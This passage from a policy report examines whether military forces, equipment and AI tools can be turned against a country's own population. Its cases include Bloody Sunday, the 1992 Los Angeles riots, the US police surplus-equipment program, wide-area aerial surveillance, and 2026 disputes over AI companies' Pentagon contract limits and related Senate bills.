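Saville, Hoyt and Toohey report in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* that the brigadier in charge authorized a limited arrest operation and told the paratroopers not to chase people down Rossville Street. Their colonel still sent a company in vehicles into the Bogside, a district where the soldiers expected to meet gunmen from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). A lieutenant fired over the heads of some civilians, and other soldiers probably mistook his shots for the start of an attack. The battalion killed 13 people and injured about as many,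 none of whom posed a threat of death or serious injury.

An officer from another regiment, the Royal Green Jackets, told the inquiry that a soldier who thinks he is under fire automatically shoots back. Yet his regiment faced stone-throwers at a barrier that afternoon and responded with rubber bullets and a water cannon, which the inquiry considered proportionate. Some combat troops can therefore manage a riot if they have suitable equipment and stay where their commander put them.

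The authorities had reason to expect trouble. The senior local police officer had advised letting the march proceed, and the parachute battalion already had a reputation for excessive physical violence, though the inquiry found that its commanders had no reason to foresee unjustified shooting. The killings strengthened the IRA and turned more of the nationalist community against the army. This political damage was serious, but it came after the deployment, and the government evidently had not expected it to be so severe.

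The soldiers also faced little legal risk. In October 2025 a Belfast judge acquitted a former paratrooper, known as Soldier F, of two murders and five attempted murders, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Finds Soldier F Not Guilty* (2025). Just Security's *Legal Progress Stalls for Northern Ireland Families* notes that he was the only British Army veteran ever charged over the killings. The judge said the soldiers responsible had lost all sense of military discipline, IrishCentral reported, but after 53 years the evidence was not strong enough to convict Soldier F.

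### Los Angeles, 1992

On April 29, 1992, a jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. At least 54 people died in the riots that followed. The governor called out the National Guard and then asked for federal troops, including about 1,500 Marines.

Schnaubelt (1997), in *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots*, describes an incident in which Marines went with police officers to a domestic dispute. Somebody fired two rounds of birdshot through the door and hit the officers. One of them shouted "cover me", which to a police officer means to aim and be ready. The Marines took it to mean keeping the enemy down with gunfire, and they fired more than 200 bullets into the house, though nobody died.

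The Marines received riot control training shortly before they entered the city, according to the Marine Corps Association's *1992*. They were unlikely to learn from a short course on crowds that the two services used the same words to mean different things.

Most of the troops in Los Angeles used very little force. Delk, in *The 1992 Los Angeles Riots*, counts only about 20 rounds fired by the Guard, although most of its soldiers went out before their rifles had the plates that prevent automatic fire. Delk commanded the Guard there and had reason to praise it, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) also reported that the Army and Marines had injured no rioters.

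Los Angeles also provides good evidence that military officers hesitate. While the Guard answered to the governor, it approved nearly every police request for help. After federalization, the military approved only about 20 percent. The federal commander, Major General Marvin Covault, said that solving the city's crime problem was not the military's mission, "nor were we trained to do so". Schnaubelt points out that the president's order had already authorized the troops to enforce the law, although many people blamed the Posse Comitatus Act for the refusals. Covault's reluctance therefore blocked legal help that the police had requested.

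The review was also slow. A typical request took six to eight hours and had to specify the exact street corner where a squad would stand. The squad needed a new approval to cross the street. The riots were mostly over by then, so the delays probably did little harm, but this also means that Covault was not defying anyone who badly needed his troops. A president in the middle of a coup would have pushed harder or found another general.

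### Soldiers as police in Cali

In *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, Blair and Weintraub (2023) report what they believe was the first randomized experiment on using soldiers as police. It took place in Cali, a Colombian city with 46.7 homicides per 100,000 residents in 2018. The army patrolled two of the city's most violent districts on weekday nights in 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 214 of 1,255 city blocks to receive patrols and compared them with blocks that were neither patrolled nor next to a patrolled one. They used official crime records, surveys of more than 10,000 people, and civilian monitors who walked with the soldiers.

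While the patrols lasted, crime was almost the same on the patrolled blocks as on the comparison blocks. In the six weeks after they ended, the comparison blocks averaged 0.16 crimes each, and the patrolled blocks averaged about 0.11 more. That is 69 percent higher but amounts to only about 24 extra crimes, and the difference was not statistically significant on the study's stricter test.

The soldiers do not seem to have been brutal. In one survey of 2,085 residents, 10 people reported verbal or physical abuse by soldiers and 72 reported abuse by police. Reports of police abuse were somewhat more common on the patrolled blocks, perhaps because Colombian soldiers can detain suspects but need the police to arrest them. The monitors recorded one minor case of verbal abuse, though the soldiers may have behaved better because they knew the monitors were watching.

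The trial is therefore decent evidence that soldiers are ineffective against street crime, but weak evidence about how they handle crowds, because patrolling a residential block at night is very different from a line of frightened soldiers facing several hundred protesters.

Many Latin American governments use soldiers as police, and Blair and Weintraub cite three earlier observational studies with similarly disappointing results. Such studies must account for the fact that governments usually send soldiers where violence is already bad or getting worse, so the soldiers may not be to blame if crime stays high afterward. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the experiment covered only one city and a few months.

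A follow-up study, *Mano dura* (Blair 2025), examined the political effects of the same patrols using surveys, interviews and a test of residents' behavior. According to the summary in Florida International University's *Mano Dura*, the patrols increased support for military policing, for punishment outside the law, and for a military coup in response to rising crime. The army became more popular even though it did not reduce crime. The risk of damaging an army's reputation is supposed to help deter rulers from deploying it, but in Cali a ruler would have gained support by sending soldiers out.

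### When the ruler sends troops anyway

Combat troops' unsuitability for police work sometimes keeps them from being used at home. In 1997 a Marine on an anti-drug patrol in Texas shot and killed a teenager he had mistaken for a threat, and the Department of Defense suspended such patrols. But this unsuitability protects people only if the government keeps the troops away, because once deployed they endanger everyone in the street.

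In a made-up example, a government faces 20 large protests. If it has a good riot force, it intervenes in 10 of them and kills one person each time, causing 10 deaths. If it has only infantry, it hesitates and intervenes in just two, but kills 50 people each time, causing 100 deaths. Because infantry are unsuited to the task, there are eight fewer interventions but ten times as many deaths. Protesters might reasonably prefer the first government, but someone worried about coups might still prefer the second, because each intervention is a chance to crush the opposition.

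Governments can also remove the barrier by building a constabulary force. China had one in 1989, the People's Armed Police, but it was poorly equipped for riots. Premier Li Peng later attributed the use of live ammunition in Beijing partly to a lack of rubber bullets and tear gas. Over the next decade the leadership expanded the force, bought it riot equipment and transferred more than a dozen army divisions to it. Since 2018 the force has answered only to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the army.

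France's mobile gendarmerie is a constabulary force in a democracy, and it has probably saved lives, since the alternative in a bad riot would be infantry. The skills that make such a force safer also make it easier for a ruler to use. But it takes years to recruit and train, so the opposition can usually see it being built.

### Drones and robots for crowd control

Machines could provide a similar force much faster. *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) repeats the common observation that military robots don't get hungry, feel fear or forget their orders. The guardsmen at Kent State were exhausted, and the paratroopers in Londonderry thought they were under attack. A robot that carries only tear gas can be hit by a stone without responding. Under a lawful government, such robots would probably save lives, but they would also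 remove one of a ruler's reasons to hesitate before using force against a crowd.

Police have used armed machines since at least July 2016, when a gunman in Dallas killed five officers and then barricaded himself. The police attached a pound of explosive to a remotely controlled robot, drove it to him and killed him. They normally used the robot for bomb disposal, and they converted it to a weapon within hours without changing its software.

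The table lists some later examples, along with one product that was on sale before Dallas.

| Machine | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli drones, 2018 | Drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border | Used on crowds |
| Police drones in Haryana, India, 2024 | Drop tear gas on marching farmers | Used on crowds |
| Campus Guardian Angel drones, Florida | Distract or pepper-spray a school shooter | State-funded trial in three school districts, 2025–26 |
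| Desert Wolf's Skunk drone, South Africa | Fire pepper balls at strikers and rioters | On sale since 2014; the maker announced an order from a mining company |
| Axon's Taser drone | Stun a mass shooter | Announced in 2022, then paused after most of the company's ethics board resigned |

Human operators control all of these machines, so somebody can still refuse to fire. But one pilot may do the work of a whole squad, from a room beyond the reach of anything the crowd throws. The farmers in Haryana used a cheap defense, flying kites to tangle the drones' rotors.

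Rules on arming police robots and drones vary widely. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones such as tear gas. In November 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let police robots kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Sinclair proposes that a machine's weapons should become less deadly as it becomes more autonomous. Under this rule, a remotely piloted robot working beside an officer could use deadly force, while a fully autonomous one could not carry weapons designed only to kill. This is a sensible way to prevent accidental deaths, but it would do much less against a coup, because a ruler can often clear a square with tear gas.

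Machines need riot training too. Their developers must teach them what a crowd is, who is surrendering and when to stop. An autonomous drone trained for combat could misread a police request much as the Marines did, and a thousand drones running the same software could make that mistake at once.

Still, retraining software has an advantage over retraining people. Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer whom Angeloni and Tremitiere quote, warned in 1999 that soldiers who become good police officers lose some of what makes them good at war. A drone could run one program at the front and another in the capital, then switch back without losing any combat skill.

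The other parts of the barrier would weaken too. A small team could replace thousands of troops, machines would not fall out with each other as soldiers can, and prosecutors would have fewer people to charge. Public anger would remain, since people can film a drone as easily as a soldier. Citizens' main protection from a purely lethal combat drone is that its weapons are too destructive for most crowds. If the same aircraft can carry either a grenade or a tear gas canister, a ground crew could remove that protection in minutes by swapping the grenade for tear gas.

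## Military equipment and surveillance systems passed to domestic agencies

A government can use military equipment at home without deploying soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act does not prevent a police officer from driving a surplus Army armored truck, or a border agency from flying its own version of an Air Force drone. Using these agencies also avoids many of the obstacles to using combat troops at home, because the people operating the equipment already work as police.

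### The law of 1981

Congress created the main legal channel in 1981, when it authorized the military to support civilian police with equipment and personnel. Mirasola, in *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*, traces the law to both parties' alarm about drugs. Some legislators complained that local commanders were refusing to help the police because they feared prosecution under the Posse Comitatus Act. The law still barred soldiers from taking part in searches and arrests, but let the defense secretary lend the police almost any equipment, provided this did not harm the military's readiness for war.

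The Pentagon did not want a role in drug enforcement, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called using the military against drugs "pretty absurd". Congress continued to pursue the idea and held at least eighteen hearings on it between 1982 and 1990. It also paid to replace equipment lent to domestic agencies so that the loans would not reduce military readiness. In the mid-1980s it set aside $24 million for twelve military cargo planes, six of which replaced planes lent to the Customs Service. Congress later put the Pentagon in charge of detecting drug smuggling by air and sea, and it now regularly provides more than $1 billion a year for the military's counterdrug work.

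Congress pushed for a larger domestic role for the military over the resistance of the military's civilian head, whereas people who worry about coups usually imagine a president pushing for that role and a legislature resisting. Charles Bennett, the congressman most responsible for the 1981 law, wrote in 1985 that Congress should repeal the Posse Comitatus Act altogether.

### Surplus for the police

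In a defense law for 1990 and 1991, Congress let the Pentagon give surplus equipment, not just lend it, to federal and state agencies for counterdrug work. Congress made the arrangement permanent in 1996, and people still call it the 1033 program after the section of the law that did so.

A police department needs several approvals to get military equipment. *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier* (Bove and Gavrilova, 2017) describes the procedure. The department must first join the program with the consent of a state coordinator and the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs it. The department then requests particular items and explains why it wants them, and both offices screen the request. Since 2016, the law has also required local civilian authorities to approve requests for weapons and other controlled items. The equipment is free, but the department pays for shipping.

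Local, state and federal officials can each refuse a request, so each formally has something close to a veto. But Masera (2021), in *Police safety, killings by the police, and the militarization*, notes that officials rarely denied requests after the withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan, because so much equipment was available. Requiring several approvals is a weak check when officials see no downside to granting them.

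The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information* puts the total value of equipment transferred since the program began at over $8.4 billion, at the original purchase price, with $164 million of that in fiscal year 2025. The true total is probably higher, because the agency was already giving the same figure when its latest annual number was for 2022. More than 8,800 agencies have enrolled. Small arms make up less than 2 percent of the items and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent, because the count includes many cheap items such as office chairs and tube socks. Their share of the value is much larger. By Masera's count, military vehicles accounted for 55 percent of the value transferred by 2014, and weapons and gear such as rifles, body armor and night-vision goggles for another 40 percent.

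The program drew little attention until August 2014, when police in Ferguson, Missouri, used armored vehicles and rifles to confront protesters after an officer killed Michael Brown. Since then, presidents have reversed one another's rules for the program.

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Barack Obama | Began a review that led to a ban on tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some other items; departments returned 126 vehicles, 138 launchers and 1,623 bayonets by April 2016 |
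| August 2017 | Donald Trump | Revoked Obama's order; tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again |
| January 2021 | Congress | Banned transfers of bayonets, most grenades, weaponized tracked vehicles and weaponized drones by statute |
| May 2022 | Joe Biden | Restored the 2015 requirements and banned silencers; departments returned 240 |
| January 2025 | Trump | Revoked Biden's order; the agency lifted the ban on silencers within weeks |
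| April 2025 | Trump | Ordered officials to increase the supply of surplus military equipment to police |

These reversals left in place only the limits that Congress had written into law and some that the Pentagon had set for itself. For example, the Pentagon stopped giving police grenade launchers in 1999 and did not resume after Trump revoked Obama's order. The statutory ban on weaponized drones is the limit most relevant to this report, but it covers only surplus military equipment and does not stop a police department from buying a drone and fitting a weapon to it.

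The latest changes may be harder to reverse than the earlier ones. Joy (2026) reports in *Removing roadblocks* that since August 2025 the agency has ranked police requests ahead of those from its other special programs, such as firefighters and schools. In March 2026 it began giving police departments ownership of their military small arms, starting with two weapons in Michigan. Departments across the country have about 40,000 of these weapons on loan. Obama could recall equipment because the federal government still owned it, but a later president will not be able to recall rifles that sheriffs own and no longer have to report on.

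### Whether the equipment changes policing

Two groups of economists reported benefits from the program in 2017. Bove and Gavrilova studied more than 176,000 transfers made between 2006 and 2012. Police might request equipment because crime is rising, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Because high military spending leaves more surplus, the study compared counties that often received equipment with counties that seldom did, in the years after high and low spending. A 10 percent increase in equipment, worth about $5,800 a year to the average county, reduced crime by 5.9 offenses per 100,000 people, or 0.24 percent of the average rate. The effect was small, but it made the program appear well worth its cost. Harris and colleagues found fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints against them.

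A third study that year pointed the other way. Delehanty and colleagues, whose paper Cole (2021) later submitted to Oregon's legislature, looked at counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire from 2006 to 2014. Their model predicted 0.287 police killings a year in a county that received no equipment and 0.656 in one that received the most in the data, an increase of 129 percent. Few counties received close to that maximum, which was about $2.5 million according to The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017). The researchers also found that better-equipped police shot more dogs. They argued that this ruled out reverse causation, because police don't request military equipment to deal with dogs. But a department that carries out many drug raids may both request more equipment and shoot more dogs.

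The Trump administration cited the two favorable studies when it lifted Obama's limits. Gunderson and colleagues later reproduced the studies' results with the earlier county-level records in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021). When they used newer audit data on individual police departments, the reduction in crime disappeared.

For example, in a hypothetical county, crime in the city falls from 1,000 offenses to 900 for reasons unrelated to equipment. A quiet suburb receives an armored truck that never leaves the suburb, and crime there stays at 100 offenses. The county's figures show an increase in equipment and a 9 percent drop in crime.

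In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Lowande drew on 3.8 million archived inventory records and found a deeper problem with earlier research. Researchers had treated a list of what departments held in 2014 as a history of what they had held all along. But in a typical three months, departments returned, destroyed or passed on more than 15,000 controlled items, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). This undermines both the studies that found more police violence and those that found less crime.

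Lowande then used Obama's recall as a natural experiment, comparing departments that had to return equipment with similar ones that did not. Violent crime and officer safety were essentially the same in both groups. Mummolo considers the two 2021 papers compelling in *Re-evaluating police militarization*, and had earlier found no benefit from special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams. But the recall covered tracked vehicles, old grenade launchers and bayonets. Few officers use bayonets on patrol, so the effect of recalling them is weak evidence of what would happen if departments lost their rifles.

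The dispute is not fully settled. Masera compared departments equally far from a military base but at different distances from the sites that store surplus, since collecting it from far away costs more. Masera attributes 64 extra police killings and 12,440 extra assaults on officers each year to the equipment. A companion paper, *Violent Crime and the Overmilitarization of US Policing* (Masera 2021), found a fall in violent crime 20 times larger than earlier estimates, but a quarter of that fall was crime that moved to neighboring areas. However, Masera measures what a department has by adding up past shipments, and Lowande showed that such records are unreliable.

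Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) explains that the government kept no inventory records from before 2014, so nobody will probably ever know exactly which departments had what equipment. For anyone designing a safeguard against coups, this gap may matter more than the crime figures, because a rule that depends on knowing where military equipment is located requires much better records.

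### From Iraq to Baltimore

Surveillance systems have moved from military to domestic use more directly. In the mid-2000s Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, led a team that built an aircraft camera system to find out who was planting roadside bombs in Iraq by continuously photographing a whole city. After an explosion, analysts could run the pictures backward to see where the bombers had come from, then forward to see where they had gone. An officer quoted in Eglin Air Force Base's *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* compared the system to Google Earth and a video recorder "on steroids".

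The system went to Iraq in 2007, the year McNutt retired. According to Persistent Surveillance Systems' *Q&As*, McNutt then set out to develop an affordable version for American cities, and the company has since flown it over Philadelphia, Compton, Dayton and other cities. The Baltimore flights began secretly. According to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 2021), the public learned of them in August 2016, several months after the police had hired the company. The city stopped the flights after an outcry.

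The police tried again in 2020, this time in public. Baltimore had recorded 348 homicides the year before, so there was a strong case for trying something new. The city's spending board approved the contract on April 1, and the planes were flying about a month later. A private charity, Arnold Ventures, paid for the program, so the city council could not have stopped it by refusing to fund it. The cameras took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. They recorded around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day.

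Each person appeared as a single dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a house and find a face or license plate on street cameras along the way. The contract, rather than the technology, limited resolution and night flights. The police had said they would delete unused pictures after 45 days, but an audit found that for the first three months they kept everything.

Local activists sued before the first flight. A district judge refused to stop the program, and a panel of the appeals court agreed in November 2020. On June 24, 2021, the full court reversed that decision, 8 to 7. It held that looking at the data was a search, because a record of everyone's movements lets the police deduce the details of their lives, and that searching the data without a warrant violated the Constitution. One dissenter, quoted in the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime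 Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*, called the ruling the "most stunning example of judicial overreach" in 31 years on the court.

By the time of the ruling, the planes had been grounded for almost eight months. The trial period ended in October, a mayor who opposed the program took office in December, and the city canceled the contract in February. Elections and public anger ended the camera flights in Baltimore, but the ruling makes it harder for police in Maryland and four nearby states to start such a program.

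### Border drones over cities

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, has flown the Predator B since 2005. The Air Force arms essentially the same aircraft with missiles and calls it the Reaper. CBP's are unarmed. A 2010 planning document raised the possibility of adding "non-lethal weapons" to immobilize targets, but the agency later said it had no plans to do so.

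Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has drones for watching the border, but other agencies can borrow them. In 2011 a North Dakota sheriff used one to check whether members of a family were armed before arresting them, in a dispute that began over six stray cows. On May 29, 2020, four days after a police officer killed George Floyd, CBP sent a Predator drone from North Dakota to circle Minneapolis, more than 200 miles from the border. CBP said that federal law enforcement partners had asked for live video, then decided they didn't need it. Homeland Security helicopters, planes and drones eventually spent at least 270 hours over protests in 15 cities.

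In June 2025 CBP flew Predator drones over Los Angeles to support immigration officers. It said it was watching over the officers' safety and not monitoring lawful protest, while Homeland Security posted drone footage of people it called rioters. The flights coincided with the military deployment that Judge Breyer later ruled unlawful, but the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply to the drones because a civilian agency flew them.

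The Army would have faced more obstacles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Use of Drones in U.S. is Constrained, Not Prohibited* describes a 2013 manual that requires high-level approval before Army drones help civilian authorities. Operators may not watch specifically identified U.S. persons unless the secretary of defense expressly agrees. The rules therefore differ sharply for two very similar aircraft. The Baltimore ruling probably would not change this, since it concerned long-term tracking and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that police need no warrant to look down from public airspace.

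### Software for finding people

Palantir, which began with money from the CIA's investment arm, became well known for software that helped American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan connect informants' reports, phone numbers and bomb attacks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its products for more than a decade. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a new system to help select people for deportation and track whether they leave. By January 2026 ICE officers also had a Palantir tool that shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the person's address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department.

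ICE bought this software from a company that had adapted what it learned in another market, as companies normally do, and no army handed it over. ICE still needs officers to knock on doors, but choosing whom to look for, and where, now takes less staff time. Congress could refuse to fund the contracts but has not.

### The case for passing equipment on

The strongest argument for the surplus program is that taxpayers have already bought the equipment, which the military might otherwise destroy. Much of it is useful and harmless. Congress gives the highest preference to disaster vehicles, such as trucks that can drive through floodwater. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Law Enforcement Support Office* lists hurricane preparations in Florida and flatbed trucks for the Los Angeles police during the pandemic. McNutt's cameras helped after Hurricanes Sandy and Matthew.

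Cost savings are a weaker argument for the border drones. Homeland Security's inspector general estimated in 2014 that they cost $12,255 per flight hour, and found little evidence that they were worth the expense.

Officer safety is also a fair argument, at least for armor, because an armored truck protects an officer approaching a gunman better than a car door does. The Cato Institute agrees but warns that such equipment can encourage riskier tactics, such as breaking down doors before dawn, when frightened residents may reach for a gun.

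Rifles spread among thousands of police departments may also pose less risk of a coup than the same rifles in one federal force. Most of the 8,800 agencies answer to mayors, sheriffs or governors, so a president who wants to seize power cannot simply order them to help. This argument does not apply to CBP or ICE, whose chiefs answer to the president.

### How fast equipment came home, and who could have stopped it

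| What came home | How long it took | Who could have blocked it | Whether anyone did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus equipment | About six weeks once the military offers it for reuse | The state coordinator, the Defense Logistics Agency and, for weapons, local authorities | Rarely after the wars; Obama and Biden later recalled some items |
| Wide-area cameras | Nine years from Iraq to Baltimore; one month from contract to flights in 2020 | The city's spending board, the mayor and the courts | The city, twice; the court only afterward |
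| Border drones | Hours, because a domestic agency already had them | CBP, or the agency asking for help | The agency that asked sent the drone home from Minneapolis; nobody is known to have objected in Los Angeles |
| Palantir's software | Years to adapt, then months for each new tool | ICE and Congress | No |

The third premise is that a force built for foreign war cannot quickly be turned inward. The first transfer of a military system to domestic use was often slow, which gave opponents time to object, but later uses were much faster. The border agency took years to add an aircraft designed for war to its fleet, but putting one over Minneapolis then took only a phone call and a few hours' flight. Someone plotting to turn force inward would not need to retask the Air Force's drones if a civilian agency had acquired similar ones years earlier, for reasons that seemed sensible then.

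The premise holds up better for weapons. Nearly everything that moved quickly was a camera or a database, and the equipment that would matter most in a coup, such as tanks and missile-carrying drones, has stayed with the military. The 2021 statute helps keep it there. But CBP's drones differ from the Air Force's mainly in that they carry no missiles, and a Predator that has already flown over Los Angeles would need only missiles to attack targets there. A veto that applied only to the armed forces would not cover an armed CBP drone, so the rule would have to cover the weapon, whichever agency owned it.

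## Rules that already treat military AI differently at home

The government's contract for an AI tool can limit how the tool is used. In early 2026 the Pentagon and two AI companies argued over such limits, and senators then introduced several bills on the same questions. Most of these contract terms and bills protect Americans from surveillance more strictly than they protect foreigners, so part of the split between home and abroad is already in writing.

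### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

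Only the surveillance limit treated home and abroad differently. In his statement on the talks, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was about their reliability and applied both at home and abroad.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell noted is illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a report carried by Newswav. If so, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon objected on principle, because it believes that an elected government, not a vendor, should set the limits on what the armed forces do.

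This argument is good because voters cannot remove Amodei, and a general cannot easily plan around a supplier who may object halfway through an operation. But until a court disagrees, the executive branch decides what is "lawful", and its lawyers have approved the boat strikes and arrests outside military bases. A company that agrees to any lawful use therefore also accepts the president's power to classify uses as lawful. The two sides disagreed more about who decides doubtful cases than about what the military should do.

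### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

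Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

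Katsas's reasoning is a problem for any veto held by a company. A supplier that can block misuse of its product can also block other uses, and the court let the Pentagon treat that ability as a security risk. A judge with a veto would be in a stronger position, because the defense secretary cannot remove a judge through a procurement decision.

### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to several limits.

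One clause in OpenAI's contract with the department rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The exceptions to that Act include the Insurrection Act, so if a president invoked it, soldiers could police a city with OpenAI's help without breaching the contract. The clause mainly repeats what the law already requires, but in practice it gives OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the department breaks the law.

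The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's stated policy. OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract bars the system from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause does not require it either.

The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, which arguably allowed monitoring under almost any constraint. Critics of the deal had an easy target there, and on March 2 OpenAI announced stronger language. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban extends to personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would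 not use the system without a new agreement. This was a real improvement, but three phrases still leave room for argument:

- "Intentionally" may exclude Americans whom the system picks up incidentally, as Section 702 surveillance does. An analyst who asked the system to map a foreign group's contacts could say that the Americans on the map were not the target. A search for a named American would be harder to excuse, since the amendment also prohibits "deliberate tracking".
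- "U.S. persons" leaves out foreign students, tourists and most migrants without permanent residence, even if they have lived in the country for years. Adding "nationals" protects few extra people, mainly those born in American Samoa.
- "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban comes on top of the law, or that it reaches only as far as the law does. On the weaker reading, the department could use the system for any surveillance that its lawyers consider legal.

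OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not escape the limits by loosening those rules later. The published wording supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by its 2023 date. OpenAI's claim is less convincing for surveillance, because "applicable laws" would ordinarily include later amendments.

OpenAI relies at least as much on engineering. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls and updates, and employees with security clearances oversee their use. It does not supply models for "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on such devices.

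That argument makes sense on a battlefield, where an enemy may jam the link to the cloud. A government would seldom face serious jamming over an American city, so a model in a distant data center could direct drones more easily there than at the front. The cloud restriction is therefore a weaker obstacle to domestic force than to foreign war. The safety software might still block the request, and OpenAI could terminate the contract after a violation. But OpenAI would first have to notice the violation and then give up a customer that had just expelled a competitor for refusing its demands.

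### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

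A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve most kinds of fully autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for an urgent military need. The directive has no stricter procedure for weapons meant for use at home. Because it is only a policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

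### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" on military AI and that this was Congress's fault. Her bill, introduced in March, would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The text on GovInfo would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". That would rule out monitoring a whole crowd to look for people of interest. But an official who wants to monitor a particular person could supply the legal basis without a judge's approval.

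The provision probably does not set a separate rule for force. "Target" could cover attacks as well as surveillance, but *AI Guardrails Act*, from Senator Slotkin's office, describes the provision only as a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is much more detailed. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track the movements of U.S. persons inside the country, map their associations, give them threat scores or build files on them. An exception for force protection would let the department look for "specific, credible, and articulable" threats to its personnel, buildings and operations. The exception seems reasonable but could be interpreted broadly, since the task force in Los Angeles also described much of its police work as protection.

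Gillibrand's bill also mentions detention, which most of the other texts do not. AI could inform a decision to detain someone or use force, but an accountable person would have to make it. A senior official would have to approve each high-risk application before the department deployed it. The secretary would normally notify Congress 15 days beforehand, but could do so up to 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

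The secretary would need Congress to pass a resolution naming each autonomous weapon and its missions, with a few defensive and other exceptions. The approval would last three years. To prevent long delays, the bill would release the resolution from committee after 20 days and limit Senate debate to 10 hours. Congress could use this procedure to approve a weapon for foreign missions only.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* has a stronger surveillance rule in one respect. The Pentagon would need a warrant or another individual court order before using AI to track anyone's location in the United States, with some exceptions for what federal law requires. Any other federal agency that received the data from the Pentagon would have to obey the same restrictions. This would close part of the gap left when domestic agencies get military tools.

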